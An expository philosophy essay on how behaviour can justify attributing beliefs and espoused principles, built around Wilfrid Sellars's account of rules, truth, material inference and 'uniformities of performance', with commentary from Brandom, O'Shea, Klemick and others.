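# Behavioural Criteria for Attributing Beliefs and Espoused Principles

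## What it is to take something as correct

People attribute beliefs and principles to one another mainly on the evidence of speech and conduct. A behavioural criterion specifies which patterns in what a reasoner says and does would justify the attribution. The reasoner may be an adult, a child, an animal or a machine, and the principles may concern anything from logic to table manners. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars discussed the connection between principles and behaviour in "Truth and 'Correspondence'" (1962), an essay about what it is for a statement to be true.

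A woman watching storms from her window says "thunder" a few seconds after each time she says "lightning". An observer could log this for a year, find no exception, and still not know why she does it. The first word may simply prompt the second, as "salt" prompts "pepper". She may believe that thunder follows lightning. Or she may take the step from one statement to the other to be correct, so that anyone who has said that there is lightning may go on to say that thunder is coming. She may also say "thunder" just because she hears it, in which case she is reporting two events and neither report depends on the other.

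Some of these women would behave differently from one another if the conditions changed. Behind soundproof glass, the woman who only reports what she hears would say "lightning" and then fall silent. The woman with the verbal habit would still say "thunder", and would probably also mutter it on meeting "lightning" in a crossword. The woman who believes that thunder follows lightning and the woman who accepts the inference would also say it behind the glass, and both would be puzzled if a neighbour told them that no thunder came. It isn't obvious that these last two differ at all.

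### Conforming to a rule, following it, stating it

A rule, as the term is used here, is a standard for what people ought to do, ought not to do or may do in some kind of circumstance. Someone conforms to a rule simply by behaving in a way that fits it. A tourist who has never heard that passengers on the London Underground stand on the right of the escalator still conforms to that rule if he stands there to keep the suitcase in his right hand against the side. An observer can describe his conduct, and the woman's run of "lightning" and "thunder", without any word such as "ought" or "correct". A pattern that can be described this way is a regularity of performance, which Sellars called a "uniformity".

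Following a rule takes more than behaving in line with it. The rule has to be part of why the person acts as he does. The commuter stands on the right because that is where one stands, and he treats departures from the rule, including his own, as mistakes. He is annoyed when someone blocks the left-hand side, whereas the tourist would at most notice.

Being able to state a rule is different from following it, and a person can do either without the other. Native speakers of English say "a big red balloon" and reject "a red big balloon", though few of them could give the rule for the order of adjectives. A student of German may correctly recite which prepositions take the dative and then use the wrong case after half of them. Following a rule also could not always depend on stating it. If a person had to put a rule into words before she could follow it, she would need a further rule for applying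 those words, and she would have to put that one into words as well. At some point she must act on a rule without first putting it into words.

To espouse a principle is to take something as what ought, or ought not, to be done, said or inferred in a kind of circumstance, whether or not one can state the principle. The philosophical use of "espouse" does not suggest a public declaration, as the ordinary use does. A speaker who balks at "a red big balloon" espouses a principle about adjective order even if nobody has ever told her that there is one.

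### Believing a statement, espousing a principle

The woman's belief that thunder follows lightning is true or false. A principle of inference permits a step, such as inferring "there will be thunder shortly" from "there is lightning". She accepts the belief by holding that thunder does follow lightning, and she accepts the principle by making the inference and allowing others to make it.

To hold the principle, she must do more than believe one more premise. Lewis Carroll published the classic argument for this in 1895, as a dialogue in which a tortoise grants Achilles two premises but declines to draw the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to grant as well that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this as a further premise and still declines to draw the conclusion. However many statements he accepts, he will not reach the conclusion until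 he takes some step as the right one to make, which is different from accepting another statement.

Carroll's regress shows that a reasoner must espouse some principles that are not among her premises, but it does not show that the principle about thunder is one of them. She could believe the weather statement, espouse only a very general principle of logic, and infer "thunder" from the two together. Sellars held that many principles with a particular subject matter stand on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Wilfrid Sellars*, gives as examples the inferences from "This is red" to "This is colored" and from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet". He called such inferences material, because they depend on what the words are about and not on the form of the sentences alone, and he denied that they are arguments with an unstated premise. Whether he was right matters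 a good deal to anyone who works from behaviour, because a speaker with the belief and general logic utters the same words in the same order as a speaker with the material principle.

### What is correct, and what someone takes to be correct

A gambler watches red come up five times in a row at roulette and concludes that black is due. He reasons this way every time, teaches his friends to do the same, and thinks anyone who bets the other way is a fool. He espouses a bad principle of inference, but all the behaviour that supports attributing it to him would be the same if the principle were good.

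So behaviour can show, at most, what somebody takes to be correct. Whether it is correct depends on the roulette wheel, or on probability theory, and watching the gambler cannot settle it. What he does can also differ from what he takes to be correct. He may bet on red one evening because he is drunk or has muddled the count, and wince when he notices. That bet was a mistake by his own standard, and an observer who took it as evidence that he does not espouse the principle would be misreading him.

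Words for mental states differ in how much they commit the speaker. We can say that a gambler thinks black is due without agreeing with him, but we can't say that he knows it without endorsing his belief. In a passage collected in Brandom's *Some Sellars Quotes*, Sellars writes that when we call a state knowledge "we are not giving an empirical description" of it. We are placing it among reasons and crediting the person with being able to justify what he says. "He espouses the principle" looks more like a report than an endorsement, but it reports that he takes something as what *ought* to be done. It is unclear whether a record of behaviour that doesn't use the word "ought" could ever be enough to support such a report.

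### Meaning as a role

Sellars (1912–89) was a scientific realist who held that science is the final authority on how to describe and explain the world. He also thought that talk of what people ought to do, say and infer cannot be reduced to description, and that human life could not go on without such talk. In most of his work on language, he tried to maintain both views.

On Sellars's account, the meaning of an expression is its role in a rule-governed practice. He read a sentence such as "'Rot', in German, means red" as classifying the German word with whatever does the job that "red" does in English, although the sentence seems to connect a word with a thing, the colour or the concept. Similarly, one might explain an unfamiliar chess set by saying that the piece with the elephant's head is a bishop, which helps only someone who already knows what bishops do.

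The job has several parts. People enter the language when they respond to what they perceive, as the woman does when she sees a flash and says "lightning". They move within it when they infer one statement from another. They leave it when they announce a resolution and then carry it out, as she would if she said "I'll bring the washing in" and did so. Sellars particularly stressed the moves within the language. A parrot trained to squawk "lightning" at every flash can only enter it. In another line that Brandom reproduces, Sellars says that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications"; otherwise they "merely label" them, as the parrot does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the inferences that fix a word's core meaning are mainly those that support claims about what would happen if things were otherwise, such as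 "if there were lightning now, there would soon be thunder".

If that is right, the explanations for the woman at the window overlap. One of them was that she has a belief about lightning. But for her word "lightning" to mean lightning, she must already take a fair number of inferences involving it as correct. An observer who credits her with the belief therefore also credits her with some principles, and cannot treat belief as the simpler hypothesis to try first.

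*Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* (Gauker, 2025) compares Sellars with Donald Davidson. Davidson gives the meaning of a sentence by stating the conditions under which it is true, and he derives that statement from a general theory of truth for the whole language. Truth comes first, and inference follows from it. Sellars reversed the order. An obvious weakness of his version is that saying "rot" does the job of "red" does not specify what the job is. A sceptic may ask which inferences belong to the role of "lightning" and which are just common opinions about storms, and the German example does not show how to answer.

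### "True" as a licence to infer

Sellars treated the word "true" in the same way. The logician Alfred Tarski had required any theory of truth to yield every equivalence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Sellars took these equivalences to express a rule of inference, whereas many readers took them to express a correspondence between language and the world. Under this rule, one may infer "snow is white" from "that snow is white is true", and vice versa. *Sellars and Pretense on "Truth & 'Correspondence'"* (Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, 2012) quotes his conclusion that "true" is "a sign that something is to be done", since inferring is something people do, and doesn't stand for a relation or a relational property of statements. If a friend tells the woman over the telephone "it's true that there is lightning", she is giving the woman leave to say "there is lightning"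 and to draw further inferences from it, not reporting a link between a sentence and the sky.

Sellars soon revised this view. According to Shapiro (2019), in *Sellars, Truth Pluralism, and Truth Relativism*, an endnote that Sellars added in 1963 withdraws the claim that a principle of inference makes up the concept of truth. Sellars proposed instead that a proposition is true when it is correctly assertible, meaning that the semantic rules of a language that can express it make it correct to assert it. Shapiro finds the new analysis unsatisfactory, and Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, whom he persuaded, call the change highly problematic. Both versions tie "true" to rules and correctness.

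Sellars distinguished "correctly assertible" from "assertible on good evidence", but some eminent readers conflated the two. Richard Rorty read him as equating truth with what we are warranted in asserting, and Hilary Putnam with what we would be warranted in asserting at the ideal end of scientific inquiry. Sellars had tried to prevent such readings by writing that to be warranted is presumably to have the support of evidence, and that defining truth this way confuses it with probability. Good evidence can favour a false statement. Being correct in Sellars's sense therefore differs from being taken as correct, a distinction the gambler example illustrated. A whole community might take an assertion to be correct, on excellent grounds, and be wrong.

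### The question about correspondence

This account of "true" applies to every kind of statement. "It is true that seven is prime" licenses "seven is prime", and "it is true that cruelty is wrong" licenses "cruelty is wrong", just as the sentence about snow does. That was Sellars's complaint about the supposed triumph of the correspondence theory. If correspondence amounts only to Tarski's equivalences, everyone can accept it, including those who think it has nothing to do with the philosophical problem of truth. But "there is lightning over the hill" seems tied to something over the hill in a way that "cruelty is wrong" does not seem tied to any object. So Sellars asked whether factual statements also correspond to objects in some way that semantics does not explain.

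Sellars thought that factual statements, taken as physical objects, have a map-like correspondence to the things they concern. He called this relation picturing. How picturing relates to truth is less clear. Shapiro distinguishes two readings. Sellars might mean that truth is something different for factual statements than for moral ones, or that truth is the same everywhere and factual truths have a further property. Shapiro points out that triangles can be isosceles or scalene without there being two ways of being triangular. He thinks Sellars's 1962 wording mostly favours the second, weaker reading, and Sellars summed up his result as a correspondence "other than truth" that accompanies truth in empirical statements.

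Armour-Garb and Woodbridge still see a tension here. If the rule of inference exhausts the concept of truth, it is odd to add that picturing is essential to understanding truth. They suggest that the rule governs propositions, which are what people assert, while picturing concerns sentences, the sounds and marks people use to assert them. On the weaker of Shapiro's readings, little tension remains, because picturing was never offered as an explanation of what "true" means.

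The same division between propositions and marks shows why Sellars needed to connect principles with behaviour. He wanted picturing to be a matter of fact, like the relation between a footprint and a foot, so he had to describe it without using "correct", "ought" or "means". But on his own theory, the rules for using a statement make it the statement it is. Without mentioning rules, he could describe a woman talking about a storm only as making noises during it. He therefore needed to find some effect of the rules in the noises themselves, and he found it in their regularities. People who take it as correct to say "lightning" at a flash, and "thunder" after "lightning", will generally do so, and the resulting pattern of noises can stand in a factual relation to the pattern of flashes and claps.

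Sellars could reason from principle to behaviour, supposing that his speakers espoused certain rules and asking what their speech would then be like. Using the connection as a test requires inferring the principle from the behaviour, and that inference needs its own defence. The behaviour may have other causes, just as a wet street is poor evidence of rain in a town that washes its streets every morning. Even where some rule is clearly at work, the behaviour may not reveal which. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, citing Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, remark that what speakers do is compatible with too many candidate norms. For example, a year's log of the woman at the window fits both the principle that one may infer thunder from lightning and the principle that one may do so only until the end of the year.

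## The principle that espousal shows in performance

In "Truth and 'Correspondence'", Sellars took it as an axiom that the principles people espouse show in their behaviour. The axiom has two parts. First, the fact that people ought to do something in a certain kind of circumstance does not imply that they do it. Cyclists ought to signal before they turn, for example, but it does not follow that any of them do. Second, if a person or a group thinks that one ought to do something in a kind of circumstance, it does follow that, ceteris paribus (other things being equal), they do it whenever the circumstance occurs. If they think that one ought not to do it, they refrain. The ceteris paribus clause allows for slips, inability and interference. Sellars's own summary is that "espousal of principles is reflected in uniformities of performance". O'Shea, in *Comments on Robert Brandom's From Empiricism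 to Expressivism* (2016), counts this among the ideas that run through the whole of Sellars's philosophy, and he tried to make it the centre of his own book on Sellars.

The axiom allows us to infer regular behaviour from a principle, but not the reverse. Most people, for example, regularly sneeze at pepper without thinking that they ought to. The axiom also implies that if people keep failing to do something, and nothing is interfering, they don't think they ought to do it. An observer can draw this conclusion only if she has some way of knowing that nothing is interfering.

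The axiom covers "ought" and "ought not", but not "may". A pedestrian who thinks she may cross on a green light can stay at the kerb without casting doubt on that belief. Many principles of inference are also permissions. After saying "lightning", the woman at the window may say "thunder", but she doesn't have to. Her principle would show more reliably in what she avoids. She would not say that there is lightning and then deny that thunder will follow, and she would object if somebody else did.

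### Why an entailment

On Sellars's view of the second half of the axiom, there could not be a nation of cyclists who thought that one ought to signal but never did, even though nothing stopped them. If a questionnaire suggested that people who behaved this way had that thought, it would have picked up something else. This is a stronger claim than a generalisation about people, like "people who think exercise is good for them take more of it", which is how a psychologist might read the axiom. She would test the generalisation by finding out who holds the principle and then watching what they do, and it might turn out to be false.

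His writings on ethics explain why. In *Sellars’ Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, Klemick places Sellars between two schools that dominated the subject when he was young. The intuitionists took "ought" to state a special kind of fact, which people grasp directly. The emotivists took it to express a feeling. If the intuitionists were right, a man could note an obligation as he might note the height of a church, and whether he acted on it would be a separate question. A feeling is closer to action, but a football fan can shout "hurrah" without any thought of playing. Sellars agreed with the emotivists that "ought" expresses something, but he did not think it was a feeling. In 1949 he wrote that "ought" expresses and instigates "the observance of a rule", and later he said that it expresses an intention.

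Sellars used "shall" as a technical word for expressing an intention and kept "will" for predictions. He held that there is a "conceptually necessary tie" between saying "I shall now do A" and doing A, other things being equal. In his example, a child who says "Now I shall raise my hand" but has no tendency to raise it has not yet learned what "shall" means. It would be odd to say instead that the child has intentions that happen not to affect his arms. Learning the word includes acquiring the tendency, which is why Sellars could treat the connection as an entailment.

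To get from "shall" to "ought", Sellars turned to intentions that people share. In his example, members of the Whooping Crane Preservation Society intend that *we* shall promote the survival of the whooping crane. Without this shared intention there would be no society. Sellars also held that if one state of affairs implies another, then the intention that the first shall be the case implies the intention that the second shall be. Suppose the cranes can survive only if a certain marsh stays wet. A member who knows this and intends that the cranes survive must, to be consistent, intend that the marsh stay wet. To intend that something shall be so is roughly to intend to do what is necessary to make it so. If stopping the county from draining the marsh requires a letter from her, she must intend to write it, and she plans to do so on Monday evening. When Monday evening comes, other things being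 equal, the plan becomes "I shall now write" and she writes.

Sellars gave the moral "ought" the same structure, but with a larger society made up of all rational beings, who intend that we shall maximise the general welfare. On Klemick's reading, someone who commits himself to "I ought not to murder" expresses his intention, as a member of that community, not to murder. If thinking that one ought to do something includes intending to do it, and intending includes a tendency to act, the second half of the axiom follows.

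Sellars allowed that a person can have a "we" intention even when nobody else shares it. The only vegetarian in a cattle town can think "we shall not eat animals", and this thought guides what she eats just as it would if others shared it.

The theory of shared intentions that Klemick sets out draws largely on *Science and Metaphysics* (1968) and later work, so Sellars could have used it to defend his 1962 axiom but did not do so at the time. Those who agree with the intuitionists that moral judgements state facts can also resist the argument, since they will see no contradiction in a person who sincerely makes such judgements and is quite unmoved by them. For them, the axiom is at best a generalisation that holds of most people.

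Paul Hurley, whom Klemick discusses, raises a difficulty from Sellars's work. "I ought to" gives a favourable verdict on an intention, while "I shall" only expresses the intention, so Hurley concludes that the later Sellars took "ought" to go beyond "shall". Klemick agrees about the verdict but thinks Sellars could account for it without giving up the analysis. On this account, a member of a society cannot, as a member, reasonably reject its founding intention, and the favourable verdict on that intention extends to whatever it implies. The axiom is safe on both readings if nobody can give the verdict without having the intention. But people do seem able to do that, since many agree that flossing every night is entirely reasonable without intending to do it.

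An account of the moral "ought" may also not carry over to inference. A person can decide to write to the county, but the woman at the window doesn't decide to expect thunder, and it would be strange to say that she intends to. Klemick notes that Sellars described the rules that fix meaning as rules of *criticism*, which helps a little. Such rules set a standard for how people speak and think, and those who espouse them can act on them deliberately by correcting a child or retracting a remark. A competent adult's speech then fits the rules because others trained her and because she still corrects herself. There are more steps between principle and performance here than in the case of the letter to the county, so more can go wrong.

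### People who do not do what they think they ought

A man thinks he ought to ring his mother on Sundays, but on many Sundays he watches football instead. Philosophers call this weakness of will: acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. If his judgement expresses an intention, his failure to ring may seem to show that he never really made it. Klemick's account of failed intentions suggests a reply. A person who says "I shall now do A" and then doesn't do A has broken a rule for using "shall", but the fault may lie in the failure to act and not in the statement. The son did intend to ring. As in the crane example, his intention could have failed at two points. His plan to ring at a certain time may never have become "I shall now ring", or "I shall now ring" may not have led him to do it.

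A man who believes he should ring his mother on Sundays, but sometimes watches football instead out of weakness of will, differs from a man who sees no reason to ring her. He rings when there is no match or when his wife reminds him at half-time, and he apologises when he has forgotten. He fails more often when the football is more exciting. If he failed just as often on Sundays when there was nothing to watch, weakness of will would no longer explain it.

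A harder, chronic case is a smoker who says every morning that he ought to stop but has not gone a day without a cigarette in thirty years. Sellars's axiom lets us say he thinks he ought to stop only if we can identify something that interferes, such as a craving that also gets him out of bed at two in the morning to look for an open shop, and can find other things he does because of that thought, such as buying nicotine patches or not keeping cigarettes in the house. Otherwise, we have to conclude that he doesn't think he ought to stop, despite what he says, because it is hard to see what else the thought would consist in.

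A landlord tells guests at every dinner party that people ought to pay their taxes, but he has hidden his rental income for twenty years without guilt. No craving explains his conduct. Sellars has to reply that the landlord does not espouse the principle he professes. Unlike the child with the motionless hand, the landlord knows what "ought" means and relies on his guests knowing it too. He may espouse a related principle. On Klemick's reading, to say that somebody else ought to do something is to express an intention that *they* do it. If the landlord reports other evaders to the tax office, he is acting on an intention that everybody except himself should pay. If he does not, he may think only that one ought to say such things at dinner, a principle he always follows.

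Some speakers report a principle without professing it. Klemick takes one such sentence from Peter Olen and Stephen Turner, who trace Sellars's early ethics back to a problem about remarks like "We disapprove of women smoking, but I don't". The speaker reports her group's view and says that she doesn't share it. Sellars's axiom mentions both persons and groups, which need separate treatment. If the group thinks that women ought not to smoke, then, other things being equal, women in the group generally don't, and one declared dissenter who smokes is no evidence against that.

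Inability can excuse a person's failure to act on a principle. A woman who cannot swim may think that one ought to go in after a drowning child, yet stay on the bank, shout for help and throw a lifebelt. Some inabilities are harder to see. Nearly everyone thinks that one ought not to hold contradictory opinions, but nobody has time to check each of his opinions against all the others. An observer who only counted the contradictions in a man's conversation might decide that he doesn't mind them. It would be fairer to show him two of his contradictory remarks together. If he then drops one, or argues that they don't conflict, he does mind. A person acts on a principle when he notices that it applies, so his failures to notice do not count against his holding it.

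### Excuses and the charge of emptiness

With so many excuses available, the axiom may look empty. "Ceteris paribus, they do it" could mean only that they do it except when they don't, which is true of everybody and every principle. The landlord could claim every year that something had interfered. If the only evidence of interference is the failure it is supposed to excuse, no behaviour could count against him.

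Claims qualified by "other things being equal" are common outside philosophy and are often not empty. For example, sugar dissolves in water, other things being equal, but not if the water is already saturated with sugar. A cook can check for this by measuring the water's density with a hydrometer before adding a lump. She can specify in advance what would excuse the lump's failure to dissolve, and find out whether that excuse applies without watching the lump. Excuses for people can meet the same two conditions.

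Two cyclists each make 200 turns in a month and signal at 160 of them. Before looking at the record, an observer decides to excuse any turn made with a shopping bag in one hand. Each rider made 40 turns with a bag and 160 without. The first signalled at 152 turns without a bag (95 per cent) and 8 with one (20 per cent). The second signalled at 128 without a bag and 32 with one, which is 80 per cent of each. The bag accounts for 32 of the first rider's 40 failures, but it appears to make no difference to the second rider, who failed to signal at 32 turns with both hands free. Something else may excuse him. Perhaps he doesn't signal when the road is empty because he thinks there is no need to. The observer can check that too, but she should state this excuse before she looks at the next month's turns.

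The timing matters because it is too easy to find an excuse afterwards. Some combination of the weather, the day of the week and the colour of the rider's jumper will match almost any set of failures by chance. A combination that really describes an interference will also predict failures in turns that the observer has not yet seen.

Nobody can list every excuse in advance. If a wasp flies into a cyclist's sleeve and she fails to signal, it would be absurd to hold this against her because the observer had not thought of wasps. The excuse is acceptable because her yelp and her sting are evidence of the wasp apart from the missing signal. An advance list helps by stopping the observer from searching for excuses afterwards, but the second condition is more important because nothing counts as an excuse without independent evidence.

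Excuses that appeal to a person's mind need more care. Often the only evidence that someone forgot to do something is that she didn't do it. If she does it once reminded, that is further evidence that she forgot. An observer may also explain a failure by a conflict with another principle, as when a doctor who thinks one ought to tell the truth lies to a frightened patient. Such conflicts are a very common way for other things not to be equal, but they are also the easiest excuse to abuse, because an observer who can invent a new principle for each failure never has to stop attributing the old one. For the explanation to hold, the doctor must also show concern to spare people distress when honesty is not at stake.

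The wording of the excuses matters too, since Sellars had to describe the regularities without words like "correct". If "other things being equal" meant "when people are speaking as they should", the clause would reintroduce the vocabulary he had to avoid. Citing a bag, a craving or a wasp doesn't raise this problem, but citing "a slip of the tongue" does, because a slip is a departure from what the speaker ought to have said. A factual substitute might be that such utterances become more frequent when she is tired, and that she usually repeats the sentence in a different form within a few seconds.

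### Norms that induce regularities

A village has a rule that the eldest woman ought to offer the king bread when he visits, but no king has ever come. If the axiom only requires that the villagers follow the rule *whenever* the king visits, they satisfy it trivially, because there have been no visits. But so do the people of the next village, who think one ought to bar the gate to him. To tell the two villages apart, an observer has to ask what the villagers would do if the king came, and perhaps look at what they teach their children or rehearse on feast days.

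Principles about the past are even harder to accommodate. Someone may think that Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon, but will never have occasion to act on that judgement. Intentions concern the present and the future, so an account on which "ought" expresses an intention has trouble with such judgements. Klemick finds Sellars's discussion of them far too brief to solve the problem. The most promising approach is probably to look for a general principle behind the judgement, such as that generals ought to obey the civil authorities, and to ask what the person would do if another general disobeyed.

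The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who has developed Sellars's work, has a version of the axiom that suits these cases better. He says that norms induce regularities. A norm here is a rule in force among a group of people, and "induce" makes explicit that the norm helps to bring the regularity about. Brandom allows for errors, where people do the wrong thing, and omissions, where they fail to do the right one. He also thinks that mere regularity is too weak. What people do has to depend on the norm counterfactually, meaning that they would have acted differently if the norm or the circumstances had been different.

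The example of two clerks shows why this is an improvement. The first thinks he ought to approve complete applications and return incomplete ones. Every application he has received happens to have been complete, and he has approved them all. The second has also received only complete applications, but he approves whatever he is given. Their records are identical and perfectly regular, but the first clerk's principle consists partly in what he would have done with an incomplete application.

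Behaviour can depend on the norm itself as well as on the circumstances. Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the rule changed and they began driving on the right. Observing traffic in the summer of 1967 could not have shown how far keeping left depended on the rule, but the change showed it overnight. It did not show why Swedish drivers cared about the rule, since anyone who wanted to avoid a head-on collision had a good reason to follow it.

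Brandom and Sellars used to discuss how norms are related to causes, and O'Shea examines where they disagreed. Both thought that the words people utter have proper and improper uses and are also physical events in what Brandom calls "a web of causal relations supporting subjunctively robust conditionals", that is, conditionals that would still hold if various things were different. Brandom criticised Sellars's account of how the two are related, though he admits that he had no better one at the time. In his later work he connects the vocabulary of norms with the vocabulary of necessity and possibility. O'Shea finds that idea in Sellars too, but he thinks Sellars's talk of picturing was about something else, namely how norms give rise to actual causal relations between utterances and things.

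On O'Shea's reading, the norms produce these causal relations and could not exist without them. If the people of a town shouted "lightning" at random, they could not keep a rule for the word going for long, because their children would have nothing to learn it from. Individual speakers can get the word wrong, and some may get it wrong most of the time, but only because most of their neighbours usually say it when there is a flash.

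## Three kinds of regularity: inference, observation and action

A single utterance can belong to several regularities at once. When the woman at the window says "lightning", she says it after a flash and before "thunder", and on washing days she may also say it before a dash into the garden. In "Truth and 'Correspondence'", Sellars sorted regularities by what they connect. Moves within a language show up as statement-statement regularities, in which one statement regularly follows another. Entries into the language show up as situation-statement regularities, in which a statement regularly follows a kind of situation. Exits from it show up as statement-situation regularities, in which a change that the speaker makes regularly follows a statement.

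It is easy to mistake one kind of regularity for another. Suppose two drivers are waiting at a red light. The first sees it turn green and says "it's green". The second cannot see the light because a lorry is in front of her, but she says "it's green" when the lorry pulls away. Over a year of commuting, both say it within a few seconds of nearly every green light, so a log of lights and words would show the same regularity for each. But the first driver is reporting an observation, while the second is inferring the light's colour from the lorry's movement, using a principle about what lorries do.

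### From statement to statement

A principle of inference shows in the steps a reasoner takes from one statement to another. Sellars modelled thought in general on speech, and she may take these steps silently, but an observer hears only what she says aloud.

*Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018) gives the inference from "this is copper" to "this conducts electricity" as an example of a material inference. If "rubber" replaces "copper", the form stays the same but the inference fails. The inference from lightning to thunder fails in the same way if "a rainbow" replaces "lightning".

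Many philosophers regard a material inference as an abbreviation that leaves out a premise, such as "whatever is copper conducts electricity". Sellars thought that Carroll's dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", made the case against them most brilliantly. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, work through that argument with a dog:

P: Fido is a dog.
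Q: Therefore, Fido is a mammal.

A critic objects that no premise links P to Q, so the reasoner adds one:

C₁: If P, then Q.

By the critic's standard this is still not enough. The reasoner now has two premises, P and C₁, and nothing that links the pair of them to Q. He adds another:

C₂: If P and C₁, then Q.

Now he has three premises and needs a C₃ to link all three to Q. Each step adds another premise, so he never concludes that Fido is a mammal.

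Suppose an observer gives Achilles and the tortoise a questionnaire. Both tick P, C₁, C₂ and as many further lines as fit on the page. Adding "Do you accept that Q follows?" would not help, because the tortoise would tick that too. The two differ only in what they do next. Achilles goes on to say that Fido is a mammal, or at least agrees when asked, and the tortoise does neither. If espousing a principle of inference affects behaviour, it must affect how a reasoner moves from one statement to another, which a list of accepted statements cannot record.

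Koons and Sachs, following Brandom, go further and hold that people begin with material inferences. On their view, a sentence like "if Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal" puts into words a step that speakers were already taking. This may well be right, but Carroll's regress doesn't establish it, because a logician can still add C₁, espouse one general rule for using it and treat every material inference as an abbreviation.

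Exceptions are harder for the logician to handle. A girl who says "he's struck the match, so it will light" would say the same on another day or in another country, but not if the match were wet or a gale were blowing. To make her inference good by its form, the logician would have to add a premise listing every exception, and nobody could finish the list. Brandom uses the term "range of counterfactual robustness" for the set of changes under which an inference would still hold. According to O'Shea, Brandom argues that nobody can describe anything, even in a sentence as simple as "this is red", without some practical grasp of such ranges. The logician could avoid the list by including "other things being equal" in the missing premise, but the girl would need the same practical grasp to apply those words.

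One statement can also follow another very regularly without anyone inferring the second from the first. An actor playing a detective says "the dog did not bark" and then "so it knew the visitor" eight times a week for two years, though he may think the argument is silly. People also recite prayers, nursery rhymes and telephone numbers in the same order every time.

The opposite mistake is probably more common, because most people leave most of their inferences unspoken. A woman who says "lightning" and covers her ears has concluded that thunder will follow, as surely as if she had said so. An observer who recorded only her words would find no statement-statement regularity and might decide that she had no principle on the matter.

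### Hume on natural inference

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, writing in the 1730s and 1740s, concluded that people come to expect an effect from its cause through what he called custom, rather than through argument. A man who has often seen a flame and felt heat expects heat when he sees the next flame, because repetition has made the one idea bring on the other. He doesn't use any premise about the future resembling the past. Hume thought that custom worked in much the same way in dogs and horses.

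Sellars agreed that such steps exist, and in a late paper, "Mental Events" (1981), he distinguished them from another kind. In Koons and Sachs's summary, a creature makes a Humean inference when it passes from "smoke here" to "fire nearby" by association. An Aristotelian inference requires logical words, as in "if there is smoke anywhere, there is fire near it". A creature with those words can think about the step as well as take it. For example, a walker sees smoke on a hillside and says there must be a fire. When his companion tells him it is steam, he says there probably isn't a fire after all.

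Koons and Sachs think that what goes on in the walker's head need not differ from what goes on in a deer's when it smells smoke and runs. On their reading, people make most of their inferences without deciding to, by learned association, just as animals do. The walker's step counts as a full inference because he can state the rule behind it and because others may ask him to defend it. If they are right, an observer could not find what makes the transition from "smoke" to "fire" more than a habit by examining the transition alone. She would have to look at what surrounds it, including what the speaker does when someone challenges it.

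Sellars thought that a machine could do part of this. In "Being and Being Known" (1960) he imagined a robot that prints what it detects on a tape. If the tape contains several pairs in which "thunder" follows "lightning", and none in which "peace" follows it, the robot prints a general statement that whenever there is lightning, thunder comes a certain time later. It cancels the statement if a contrary pair turns up. Hume's man, by contrast, ends up with an expectation. The robot's statement is only one more line on the tape, as C₁ was one more premise on the tortoise's list. Unless the robot's wiring also makes it print "thunder" after the next "lightning", it will fail to draw the conclusion, as the tortoise did.

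### From situation to statement

A woman looks at a leaf in daylight and says "Green here now". On Sellars's account, as O'Shea sets it out, a judgement like hers normally has three features. She responds with a thought that has a definite content, that something here is green. The green thing reliably causes this response. Sensations are causes that come between the leaf and the thought, but she does not use them as evidence to infer that there is a leaf.

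Her report is therefore not an inference, because she is responding to a leaf and not reasoning from something she already accepts. She doesn't need a premise such as "this looks green" either. Sellars (1956), in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, an extract from his essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", holds that recognising that something *looks* green depends on having the concept of *being* green, which involves knowing in what circumstances one can tell a thing's colour by looking at it. Someone who says "it looks green in here" is usually holding back from saying that it is green because she has doubts about the light. In good daylight, the woman has no such doubts.

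The philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin would still call her report an inference, in a broadened sense. He holds, with Brandom, that a word gets its meaning from its role in inference. This works well for "and", but the meaning of "dog" also has to do with dogs themselves. Peregrin therefore allows inferences from situations to utterances, and from utterances to actions, so that the theory covers the whole use of "dog". O'Shea objects that this stretches the word "inference" so far that it loses its usual meaning, and that the theory can do without it. Ordinary inference already enters the account in two other places. The woman's response counts as the thought that something is green only because she can infer other things from it, such as that the thing is coloured and not red. And if somebody doubts her, she can argue that people with normal eyesight, in light like this, are generally right about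 colours. This argument has to be available, but she does not have to go through it to see the leaf.

O'Shea seems to have the stronger argument, and the drivers at the traffic light show that the dispute is not just about a word. A passenger could make the driver behind the lorry take back "it's green" by pointing out that the lorry is only creeping forward to make room for a bus, because that removes her premise. The same remark would make no difference to the driver in front, whose statement doesn't depend on a premise about the lorry. If we called both statements inferences, we would need a new word for this difference.

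The principle behind a report is also unlike a principle of action. "Say 'green' when something is green" cannot be an instruction that the speaker follows, because she would first have to know that the thing was green. Sellars used this point against philosophers who thought that all knowledge of fact starts from wordless moments of awareness. If making a report were a matter of following a rule of action, the speaker would need such a moment first, and any explanation of how she knows would have to start from it. He replied that some "oughts" concern how things ought to *be*, rather than what someone ought to do. In an example he used elsewhere, a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, which gives the clock's owner, but not the clock, something to do.

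In the same way, it ought to be the case that speakers of English, other things being equal, respond to green things with "green". Parents act on this principle when they praise a toddler for saying "green" to a leaf and correct her for saying "blue". The training can work even if the toddler doesn't know there is a standard. Her consistently correct reports are good evidence that the people around her espouse a principle about the word "green", but much weaker evidence that she does.

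### Parrots, photocells and the authority of a report

A photocell with a loudspeaker can play the word "green" whenever green light falls on it, and an owner can train a parrot to squawk "green" at leaves. Either may be more reliable than most people. Koons and Sachs adopt Brandom's term for such things, "reliable differential responders", and point out that almost anything can be one, including a lump of iron that rusts in water.

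In a passage that O'Shea quotes, Brandom remarks that the parrot does not treat "that's red" as incompatible with "that's green", as following from "that's scarlet" or as implying "that's coloured". Training it to squawk "coloured" after "red" would add one statement-statement regularity, but the parrot would still be a long way from having the concept of red, because the word "red" is connected to a great many others. Brandom does not say how many inferences would be enough, and there may be no exact number.

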